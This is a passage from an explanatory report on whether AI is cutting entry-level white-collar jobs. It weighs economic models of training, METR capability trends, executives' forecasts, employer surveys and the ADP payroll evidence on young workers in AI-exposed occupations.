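| Most junior work | $80,000 a year | $100,000 a year | 1.1 years | $89,000 |
| Basic junior work, and doubles experts' output | $60,000 a year | $200,000 a year | 5 years | $368,000 |

The gains in the table leave out what the firm spends on recruiting and teaching. If that spending came to $100,000, the firm would still train juniors when AI did only the basic work, but would stop once AI did most of the work.

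Garicano and Rayo call the ratio of trained output to the floor the "expertise leverage ratio". Training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI when this ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), but it can still pay when the ratio is lower. With a floor of $80,000 and a trained output of $200,000, the ratio is 2.5, yet the simplified firm gains about $367,000, twice as much as without AI.

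The model therefore supports the pessimists only if AI gets better at juniors' work faster than it raises experts' output. Rayo calls this a race between the floor and the ceiling. A firm could track the race by comparing what a trained employee produces using AI with what AI produces alone. If that gap were widening in most professions, this part of the case would fail. Governments could also replace the lost payment. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training in judgment.

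*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes how training can deteriorate even if no junior job disappears. In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. A novice who works alongside an expert picks up that expert's tacit knowledge and reaches the same level of skill. Novices can't borrow to pay for a place with the best experts, because a lender can't repossess what someone has learned, so they can offer only their labour in exchange.

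In a simple example, four experts have skill levels of 10, 6, 4 and 4. The best two each need four novices, and the other two can't afford any. Each novice reaches the level of the expert they work for, so the novices' average skill is 8. Machines then take over half the routine work, so the best two experts need only two novices each. The other four novices become cheap enough for the weaker experts to hire. All eight still have jobs and the economy produces more, but the next generation's average skill is only 6, and it will pass on less to its own novices.

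Automation can have the opposite effect if it allows the best experts to run more projects. An expert who needs half as many novices per project but runs three times as many projects will train more people than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but he notes that there are no data yet on where the affected young workers end up, only anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Counting entry-level jobs can't show which case is right, because the effect in his model depends on who the juniors learn from.

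Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model a more direct route, in which workers gain skill from the tasks they perform and may later become managers. In any of these models, a shortage of experts would appear only when today's missing juniors would have become senior, so the training step is the hardest to test now. Early signs would include rising pay for people with five to ten years' experience and complaints from firms that they can't find such workers.

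### The pace of improvement

Students starting a four-year degree will compete with the AI of four years from now. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports how long skilled people took to do a set of tasks and which of those tasks AI models could complete. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

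In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person. Even if the doubling slowed to its old rate of seven months, the horizon would reach about 3,100 hours in four more years, or a year and a half of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but AI could cover most of what a graduate does in the first year of a job even if it ended sooner.

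METR's tasks are largely software tasks with answers it can check, so the horizon applies most to programmers and much less to trainee solicitors or marketing assistants. METR also tried some tasks that require judgment. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The models' weakness in judgment offers students limited comfort, because firms want judgment mainly from senior staff.

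A 50% success rate is less of a problem for an AI than for an employee if someone can check the AI's answer quickly and ask it to try again.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human timings were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

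Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises the more serious objection that real work is messier than test tasks. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work only about 18 months behind the tests, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. If he is right, firms' need for juniors will fall much more slowly than METR's trend suggests.

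### Who holds this view

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in June, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), that he thought large, long-term job losses might be inherent in a technology that reproduces human thinking so broadly.

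In September 2026 Anthropic described how the American job market might change under three levels of AI disruption. Jassem (2026) wrote in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* that the loss could happen in four years. By November, Puri (2026) was reporting a milder warning from Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. He said AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

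Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so his forecast that AI can replace half of junior staff is also a claim about what its product can do. But warnings of mass unemployment may alarm customers and regulators. IT之家 notes that several AI executives, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had begun to talk less about job losses and more about productivity as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

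Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei. McCrory's statement counts against any claim that the losses have already happened, but Amodei's prediction was about the years to 2030.

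Other business leaders are divided. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, as worrying that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years. That spike did not appear that summer. Bill Gates was "especially worried about young people". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and Altman said he had expected more displacement by now.

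Economists who have worked out the argument in detail are more cautious about it. Garicano described his own hiring figures as only the weakest kind of correlation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say only that the automation of checkable tasks may explain their data. In both Garicano and Rayo's model and Ide's, the outcome can go either way.

Amodei's 2025 forecast extends to 2030. Official statistics will show whether unemployment has reached 10% by then, but his claim about half of entry-level white-collar jobs will be harder to judge because he would first have to say which jobs count as entry-level.

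## The case that the fear of replacement is overstated

Optimists can accept that AI will soon do much of the work junior analysts do now and still expect plenty of jobs for graduates. In their view, cheaper work attracts more customers, and firms take so long to reorganise around a new technology that new kinds of work have time to appear. Many of them also suspect that companies blame AI for job cuts they wanted to make anyway.

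### When higher productivity adds jobs

When analysts can write reports twice as fast, a firm needs half as many analysts only if clients keep buying the same number of reports. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly customers respond to price. If *e* is 2, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 2%.

Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by *g*, and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to 1/*g* of its old level, and sales grow by a factor of *g* to the power *e*. But each worker now produces *g* times as much, so the amount of labour the industry needs changes by

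$$\frac{g^{e}}{g} = g^{\,e-1}$$

If AI raises output per worker by half, so that *g* = 1.5, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 22% | Down 18% |
| 1 | Up 50% | Unchanged |
| 2 | Up 125% | Up 50% |

Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* shows that employment in American textiles, steel and cars grew strongly for many decades while productivity rose very fast. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on these industries and finds that automation at first added jobs because demand was highly elastic. Once customers had most of what they wanted, further productivity gains reduced employment.

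A student can ask how much more of a field's product people would buy if it became cheap. A company needs one audit a year however little audits cost, but a small business that could never afford its own software might order some at a tenth of the price.

An industry can lose workers without total employment falling. In the top row, customers pay a third less for each unit and buy 22% more, so they spend 18% less in total. They can spend the difference on other things, which workers have to produce.

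The formula makes the generous assumptions that labour is the only cost and that firms pass their savings on to customers. If wages make up 60% of the cost of a report and the other costs stay the same, a 50% rise in output per worker cuts the price by only 20%. Employment then grows by about 4% instead of 50% when *e* is 2, and it shrinks if *e* is below about 1.8. If firms face little competition and keep the old price, sales don't grow and a third of the jobs disappear.

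The formula also treats all workers as interchangeable, so it doesn't show whether the new jobs would go to graduates or to people with ten years' experience. Nobody knows what *e* would be for legal advice or market research at a fraction of today's prices, because customers have never faced such prices.

### Exposure is not adoption

A high exposure score does not change a job until an employer uses AI, and many do not yet. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that about 20% of American firms use AI, based on a Census Bureau survey. In a household survey, more than 40% of workers said they used AI at work. That figure is higher partly because large firms, which employ many people, are more likely to adopt AI. But only 5% of firms in the Census data reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

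Businesses can also use AI without reorganising around it. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 110 heads of human resources in late 2025. It found that 95% of their organisations had introduced AI in some form within the past year, but only one in five had got significant value from it.

Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had invested heavily in personal computers, but they also needed to adopt new software, retrain staff and reorganise work. SIEPR dates the measurable returns to the late 1990s. If AI took as long, someone starting university in 2026 would be in their thirties, with a decade of experience, by the time its full effects arrived.

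The two sides disagree about whether AI will take that long. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, describes a "patient" camp, which includes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect adoption to take decades because AI makes errors and lacks some abilities, and because organisations are hard to change. Test results can support either side. In OpenAI's GDPval, which uses work tasks that take people seven hours on average, expert judges preferred the newest models' answers to human workers' 83% of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses the longer projects a freelancer might take on, the best systems matched human standards on 2.5% of tasks in March 2026.

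The 2.5% figure is already old. If METR's time horizon has kept to its recent trend, it has doubled twice since that figure was measured. The organisational obstacles will probably outlast the technical ones, because even with a better model, organisations still have to decide who signs off its work and how it gets access to a client's records.

### New work and who moves into it

In May 2026 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay by David George, one of its partners, that called the "AI job apocalypse" a complete fantasy. George accused the pessimists of the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. People's wants are not fixed, he argued, so when one thing becomes cheap they find others to spend money on. He pointed out that the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week, but people kept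 working and bought more instead.

Lichtenberg reports several of George's examples. Mechanisation in the early twentieth century removed farm jobs equal to about a third of American employment, yet farm output nearly tripled and the workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. After the spreadsheet arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, similarly argues that Microsoft Excel made financial analysis cheap enough for many more businesses to use.

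New work seldom goes to the people who lost the old work, so the spreadsheet example is more encouraging for students than for bookkeepers. Students haven't yet spent twenty years on the old job. A farmer's child could start in a factory more easily than the farmer could. This may be the best reason for students to worry less than older workers, but it depends on the new occupations still hiring beginners.

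### AI as an excuse for cuts

The Miami Herald, citing CNBC, reports that AI topped the list of reasons for planned American job cuts for the first time in May 2026, when employers linked 38,579 cuts to it. That figure relies on employers' own explanations, and they may have chosen to blame AI because it sounds more modern than admitting they had hired too many people.

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, calls AI the "silver bullet excuse" for job cuts. Angelo (2026) reports in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* that he thinks companies are 75% overstaffed. Fairlie and Wu also quote him as arguing that until December 2025 AI was "not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. That would discredit AI as the explanation for layoffs before then, but not for later ones.

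SIEPR's economists are also sceptical. They think that AI automation may explain some narrow layoffs, while others reverse pandemic over-hiring or free up cash to invest in AI. In the last case AI is a cause of the layoffs, but it has not taken over the work, so the layoffs are not evidence that it can do those jobs.

According to SIEPR, however, human-resources executives told researchers that AI's effects were clearer where companies merged roles or avoided hiring. Companies do not have to justify leaving a post empty, so they could be exaggerating AI's part in layoffs while its effect on hiring goes unreported.

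### Who makes the case

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the most prominent optimist, says AI will create jobs rather than eliminate them, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026). He argues that a person's task is not the same as their job, The Next Web reports in *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'*. That is true, but employers can still combine the tasks that AI leaves into fewer jobs.

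Huang's company sells the chips that the AI industry runs on. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and Lichtenberg points out that a technology with a reputation for destroying jobs attracts regulation and puts off customers. Their commercial interests are a reason to check the evidence from Huang and the firm, just as Amodei's interest is a reason to check his evidence for the other side.

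Sam Altman of OpenAI has become more optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* reports that in May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level white-collar jobs would have disappeared by then. He later wrote that he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*. Both remarks are about the past, and Fortune reports that, when discussing companies that falsely blame AI for layoffs, he also said he expected its real effect on jobs to become "palpable" within the next few years.

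Researchers with less at stake tend to defend a milder version of this case. SIEPR researchers, including a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, think AI's effect on total employment is probably small for now but may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. In Britain, Charlie Ball, a labour-market specialist at the careers service Prospects, writes in *The graduate jobs market isn’t collapsing* (2026) that he and his colleagues "have looked in vain for compelling evidence" that AI is commonly replacing graduates. He suspects cuts in public-sector recruitment are to blame instead. Other researchers point to higher interest rates or remote work.

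### What employers say they plan

British employers' hiring plans seem less alarming than young people's fears. Prospects' *AI and Early Careers* (2026), a joint project with the Institute of Student Employers, is based on answers collected between November 2025 and January 2026 from 710 users of the Prospects website and 30 of the institute's member organisations. Among the young people, 13% had changed their career plans because of AI, and 69% of those gave fear of replacement as a reason. But 53% of the employers expected entry-level hiring to hold steady over the next three years, 27% expected it to grow and 17% planned to cut it. They said uncertain markets, restructuring and tight budgets were affecting hiring more than AI was.

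Those percentages represent 16, 8 and 5 employers. If three of the 16 had chosen "cut" instead, as many would have expected cuts as growth. Tyler (2026) adds, in *AI early career fears rise, but employers focus on evolution*, that about a quarter did not predict how many roles AI would replace. Of the rest, half expected it to replace 1% to 10% of roles and 18% expected 11% to 25%. So about two-thirds of those who made a prediction foresaw some replacement, although the headline in Times Higher Education was that most employers had no plans for it.

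A more optimistic survey followed in October 2026. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reports that 81% of firms planned to increase early-career hiring over the next two years. The consulting firm Korn Ferry published the research, and AMS, a Korn Ferry company that handles recruitment for employers, took part in it. Roughly half of the respondents didn't know how AI would change their entry-level roles, so it is hard to see how they could be sure how many early-career hires they will need.

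A year earlier, Korn Ferry (2025) reported that 43% of companies planned to replace some roles with AI. Of these, 37%, or about 16% of all the companies, were targeting entry-level jobs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a firm can remove some junior posts and add others.

Chief executives gave a much gloomier answer. Oliver Wyman Forum's *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026), a survey of 415 chief executives, found that 43% planned to make junior hiring a lower priority within a year, up from 17% the year before. But among the companies furthest ahead in using AI, 24% planned to hire more juniors.

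In the United States, the Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruitment leaders. About 46% expected their use of AI to increase entry-level hiring in 2026, and 17% expected it to reduce hiring.

| Who answered | What they expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 British employers | 27% more entry-level hiring, 17% less, over three years | Prospects |
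| Firms in Korn Ferry's October 2026 research | 81% more early-career hiring over two years | Human Resources Director |
| Nearly 1,500 American executives and recruitment leaders | 46% that AI would raise entry-level hiring in 2026, 17% that it would cut it | Strada Institute for the Future of Work |
| 415 chief executives | 43% a lower priority for junior hiring within a year | Oliver Wyman Forum |

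Recruitment leaders may sound more hopeful than chief executives because hiring is their job, and few would want to tell a researcher that their firm had given up on young people. Chief executives may want to impress investors with how much AI can do, and neither group has to act on its answers.

These surveys also count every firm equally, whatever its size. If nine firms each plan to hire ten more graduates and a tenth plans to hire 200 fewer, 90% of firms plan to increase graduate hiring, but there would be 110 fewer openings overall.

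Hiring plans also change quickly. In November 2025 American employers expected to hire 1.6% more new graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous class, according to *Job Outlook 2026* (2025), from the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE). By April the figure was 5.6%, according to NACE's *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). If a forecast for students about to graduate can move that far in five months, one that looks three years ahead deserves little weight. Gartner's survey is better evidence because it covered something that had already happened: 22% of human-resources heads said at least one leader in their organisation had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI. However, one leader's decision is enough to put a whole company in the 22%.

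The British forecasts have held up so far. In October 2026, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) reported that graduate jobs had stabilised, though employers were still receiving a record 141 applications for each one.

The largest figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), which forecasts 89 million more jobs by 2032, based on a survey of more than 1,500 employers in 55 economies. It puts one worker in seven at risk of being left behind. But the forecast covers workers of every age and also reflects ageing populations, energy and trade, so it can't isolate AI's effect on graduates.

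### The pessimists' reply

Pessimists accept that earlier machines created work, but they point out that those machines did a narrower range of things. A tractor couldn't keep accounts, so people who left farming could find work in factories and offices. Generative AI is improving at programming, drafting, translation and analysis at the same time, and a displaced office worker would normally move between these fields. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes, says that if companies build AI that can do whatever people can, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

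Pointing out the lump of labour fallacy is a weak answer to Korinek, who can agree that the amount of work isn't fixed. New work employs people only if they do it better or more cheaply than machines, or if customers insist on a person. Likewise, the money that customers save on cheaper reports creates few jobs if they spend it on other things that AI produces.

Lichtenberg adds that underestimating displacement would do more harm than overestimating it. If governments prepare for mass displacement that never comes, they will have spent money on retraining that few people needed. If they trust optimists who turn out to be wrong, millions of people could lose their jobs before adequate help exists. This is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't make displacement more likely.

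Employment in a profession can also grow while the number of junior jobs falls. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, 200 of them juniors. AI makes its services cheaper, so demand grows and employment rises by 10% to 1,100. But because seniors can now supervise AI instead of trainees, the juniors' share falls from 20% to 12%. The profession then has 132 juniors, about a third fewer than before. Optimists could be right about demand, slow adoption and new work for experienced people, and graduates could still have trouble finding jobs. Researchers therefore have to count young workers separately rather than rely on total employment.

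## Has employment fallen for young workers in exposed occupations?

The most detailed count of young American workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million people. At a sample of these firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about a tenth in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and June 2026, and rose by about a tenth in the others. Government records show a similar pattern. Economists are much less sure how large the gap is across the country, or how much of it would remain if exposed jobs weren't mostly jobs for graduates.

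### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of their study in August 2025 and the latest in August 2026. They followed firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Using the same firms throughout stops the totals from changing just because ADP wins or loses a client, but it leaves out new firms and firms that have closed.

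The researchers ranked occupations by their Eloundou exposure scores and split them into fifths with equal numbers of occupations. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives and receptionists. The least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and construction labourers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results every month, reports that the most exposed fifth held 38% of the workers in its sample in November 2022, while the least exposed held 6%.

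The August 2026 version reports six findings:

1. AI has not caused visible job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers elsewhere. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
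3. The gap is growing. On the same measure it was 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving.
5. It appears where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. Where they use it mainly as a helper, employment has held steady or risen.
6. Firms have adjusted the number of jobs and left base pay almost alone.

Total employment could keep rising because people aged 22 to 25 make up only 7.4% of the sample. In 2022, 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Losing 11% of those jobs removes only about half a percent of the sample's employment, which growth among older workers easily offsets.

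### Where the 19% comes from

The headline figure sets the fall of about 11% in the two most exposed fifths against the rise of about 10% in the other three, and

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81$$

which is 19% short of keeping pace.

Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 were in others. By June 2026, this age group held about 51 jobs in exposed occupations and 47 in the others, or 98 in total. The age group as a whole lost ground, since employment of 35- to 40-year-olds grew by 11% over the same period, but it lost much less than the headline suggests.

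The size of the fall depends on how missing job titles are handled. ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers, and the researchers filled many of the gaps from the same person's earlier or later records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations is 12% below its 2022 level with the filled-in titles and 8% below without them.

Women make up more of the workforce in exposed occupations. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year for early-career women and 2.5% for early-career men. But young women have also done worse than young men in the least exposed fifth, where their employment grew by 1.3% a year against 2.7%. The gap in growth between the most and least exposed occupations is therefore similar for both, at 5.8 percentage points a year for women and 5.2 for men. Women's losses are larger mostly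 because more of them work in exposed occupations.

The decline has sped up. Fortune (2026) reports that employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8% up to April 2024 and has fallen by more than 4% a year since. On the study's current calculation, the gap grew by four points in a year. The headline figures suggest six, rising from 13% in the first version, which used data to July 2025, to 16% in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2025 version and 19% now, but the two older figures were calculated differently.

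The older calculation compared young workers within the same firm. If a software company loses customers and hires fewer young people in every role, while a supermarket chain expands and hires more, employment of young programmers will fall relative to that of young shelf-stackers even if AI has had no effect. Comparing programmers with cleaners at the same company removes this difference between firms.

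These within-firm estimates became less certain when the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, although the simple comparison hardly changed. Under their 2025 rules about which firms to include, the decline for the most exposed fifth is now about 5%, less than half the original estimate and small enough to be chance. For the next most exposed fifth it is about 12%, much as before. Looser rules give declines of about 7% and 11%, neither of which is likely to be chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much AI is responsible and how far the ADP results apply to the wider economy.

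### Fewer hires, not more departures

A group's employment can shrink because more people leave or because fewer are hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker appeared on a firm's payroll and a departure whenever one disappeared from it. Since 2022, both have become rarer for workers of every age, a pattern economists call "low hire, low fire". Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce. Hiring, however, fell more in the most exposed jobs.

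The study also compares two mostly different sets of young people, because almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026. The second set can be smaller without anyone having been dismissed. A decline without dismissals is consistent with the Axios poll in which only 3% of young Americans said they had lost a job because of AI.

A general hiring slowdown could produce the same gap without AI. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, when a hiring freeze can keep them out. Many young people in less exposed work got their first job at 18. To test this explanation, the researchers compared groups where people start work at more similar ages. They found a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the numbers for that age group are small and volatile. A general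 slowdown is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Graduates who do get into exposed occupations don't seem to start on lower salaries. After inflation, starting pay for young hires shows no clear relationship with exposure. But the payroll data cover only base pay, so they would miss cuts to bonuses and share awards, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations. Employers are also slow to lower salaries, even for new staff, so a pay gap could still appear later.

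### Layoffs in California

Unemployment records offer a separate check on departures. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted claims by the exposure of the applicant's last occupation, which applicants choose from a list. California pays the benefit to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Up to May 2026, the researchers found no statewide rise in claims from highly exposed occupations beyond the usual seasonal swings. Those occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19.

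Unemployment claims rose after ChatGPT's release among college graduates in highly exposed occupations, and rose sharply among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. They were also high in the information and professional services industries. In many of these groups, claims were still above their pre-pandemic level in May 2026. Hyman and colleagues warn that technology firms were also reversing the rapid hiring of the remote-work boom during this period, though this explains claims made in 2025 and 2026 less well. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) extends the series to October 2026, when claims from highly exposed occupations fell 1.3% to about 49,800 a month.

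The rise among graduates seems to conflict with the ADP finding that departures haven't increased. But Hyman and colleagues counted workers of every age in one state with an unusually large technology industry. The tracker's charts omit claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few of them, and graduates who have never held a job normally can't claim. These figures would hardly change even if Californian firms stopped recruiting graduates altogether.

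### Jobs where AI does the task

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use its chatbot, Claude. The index links conversations to the tasks in each occupation and classifies them as automation or complementary use. Automation means handing over a whole task, such as formatting a document, while complementary use includes developing a marketing plan with Claude over several exchanges or asking it to check a piece of work.

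Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automation, complementary use and total use in one calculation for each age group. They measured differences between occupations in standard deviations, which reflect how widely occupations are spread around the average. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and smaller for older groups. Complementary use had no clear link with young people's employment, but among workers in their forties it was associated with about 2 points more employment growth.

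This is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would reduce employment in jobs where people delegate to Claude but not in jobs where they consult it. But the evidence has weaknesses. Claude did the classifying, its users are disproportionately technical, and the tasks people hand over whole may also be the ones that firms find easiest to send abroad. That complementary use is harmless is also little reassurance to students, because the gains so far have gone to workers about a generation older.

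The researchers also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge. They had another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate more than 7,500 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much codified and how much tacit knowledge each requires. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and faster for older workers in jobs that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

Differences between states give some further support. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. But the high-use states probably include those with the largest technology industries, where firms had other reasons to cut back.

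### What the gap looks like after controls

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth, first without adjustment and then holding other characteristics of the occupations constant. Each figure below is the number of percentage points by which growth in the most exposed fifth lagged behind. The main results use firms present in the data since 2018, and a second set uses firms present since 2021.

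| What the comparison holds constant | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees | 8.0 | 5.1 |

The technology industry's troubles explain little of the gap. Leaving out computer occupations narrows it from 19.3 to 19.0, and leaving out technology firms narrows it to 16.6. Remote work also explains little of it, though another team, using online career profiles instead of payrolls, found that remote work mattered more than AI.

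Rising interest rates were an obvious possible explanation for the decline, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) addresses this explanation with a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation has responded to past rate changes. Occupations more exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to rates, and construction, which has little exposure, is highly sensitive. This is good evidence against a simple version of the interest-rate explanation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that low rates in 2021 had inflated office hiring in particular, because the measure relies on rate changes before 2020, which affected employment largely through goods-producing industries. The measure also combines workers of all ages.

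Education is the only control that makes a large difference. With degrees held constant, the gap halves to 9.1 points, which is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. With all the controls, it is 8.0 points and not significant at any conventional level. Its margin of error runs from about 19 points behind to 3 points ahead, so the data are compatible with both the original estimate and no effect.

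The estimate is so imprecise partly because exposed and unexposed occupations hardly overlap in education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so researchers can't compare highly exposed occupations that have a larger share of graduates with barely exposed ones that have the same share.

### Why the education control is ambiguous

Holding education constant may hide much of AI's effect. If AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and lectures, it will do the most damage in jobs that require a lot of schooling, and controlling for schooling would remove much of that damage from the estimate. Similarly, a study of whether smoking shortens lives would miss most of the harm if it compared only people with equally healthy lungs, because lung damage is one of the main ways smoking kills. If AI does work this way, the 18-point gap is the better estimate.

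Factors other than AI may have hurt graduates. For example, school and university closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates with weaker skills, making employers more selective. Graduate jobs would then have declined even without AI, and the decline would appear linked to AI exposure only because exposed jobs are graduate jobs. In that case, the 9-point gap is the better estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

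The link between the codified-knowledge ratings and young people's employment also fades once the researchers allow for education, so the ratings don't help distinguish between these readings. The link would fade if codified knowledge and schooling were nearly the same thing, but also if AI had not affected young people's employment.

The pattern differs with the share of workers who have degrees. In occupations where fewer than 30% do, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, such as bank tellers and office clerks. A decline in the quality of university education can't explain that, because most of these workers don't have degrees. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell in general, and exposure made much less difference. The 19% gap is mostly between graduate jobs and other jobs, so it gives a student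 choosing between two graduate careers only weak grounds for expecting the less exposed one to be hiring more.

### The pandemic boom

In these data, exposed occupations did well during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home but cleaners and waiters could not. By mid-2020, the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, compared with 2018–19. That gain had roughly disappeared by November 2022, and the most exposed fifth has since lost about another 17 points relative to the least exposed.

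Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the gap only reflected a boom unwinding, it should have stopped at its pre-boom level. It went well past that level and was still widening in 2026, after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

A sceptic can point out that the pace of decline barely changed after ChatGPT appeared. The exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly two and a third years before its release and 17 in the three and a half years after it, or about 5 points a year in both periods. The line from mid-2020 onwards shows no visible break at the release. One cause may have taken over from another at about the same speed, but a more gradual change in the demand for young office workers may also explain both declines.

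### Is the gap as large outside ADP?

The ADP sample overrepresents manufacturers, wholesalers, large firms and workers in exposed occupations, and underrepresents shops and restaurants. Its total employment grew by 6.3% while official American payrolls grew by 3.1%, probably because firms that stay in the data for years are the ones doing well. Outside economists can't rerun the analysis because the records are private, but the researchers publish results for each occupation.

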